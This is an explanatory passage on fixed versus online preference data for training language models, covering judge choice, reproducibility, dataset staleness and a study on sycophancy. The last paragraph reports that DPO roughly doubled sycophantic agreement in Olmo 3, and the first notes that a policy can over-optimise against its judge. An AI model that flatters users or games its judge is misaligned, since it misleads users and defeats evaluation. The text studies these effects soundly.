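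A cheaper judge may be good enough for a fixed dataset. When Ai2 had five models rank the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, the resulting policies' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. That result may not hold online, where the policy can over-optimise against the judge. Meta had a related problem improving Llama 3's coding. Fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help, and could make it worse, until Meta added feedback from running the code.

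A fixed dataset also lets researchers repeat each other's experiments and change one thing at a time. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same two SFT models on each of five widely used preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's, and published annotated versions of three of them. An online run has no dataset to share until it is over, and repeating it would require the same judge, which may be a commercial model that its owner later withdraws.

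Fixed datasets go out of date. Ai2's own mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Ai2 suggests that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. A developer can update a dataset without switching to online training by keeping the prompts and replacing the responses, as Ai2 did when it reused UltraFeedback prompts for Olmo 3.

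Training on pairs that nobody has judged can also make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often models sycophantically agree with users. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from large and small Qwen3 models produced more of this behaviour than training only on the pairs that GPT had ranked. When the larger model's response is always the preferred one, DPO can reward any habit that is more common in that model's responses, good or bad. A judge comparing fresh responses could detect the habit as it developed, but this would help only if the judge did not also favour sycophantic responses.
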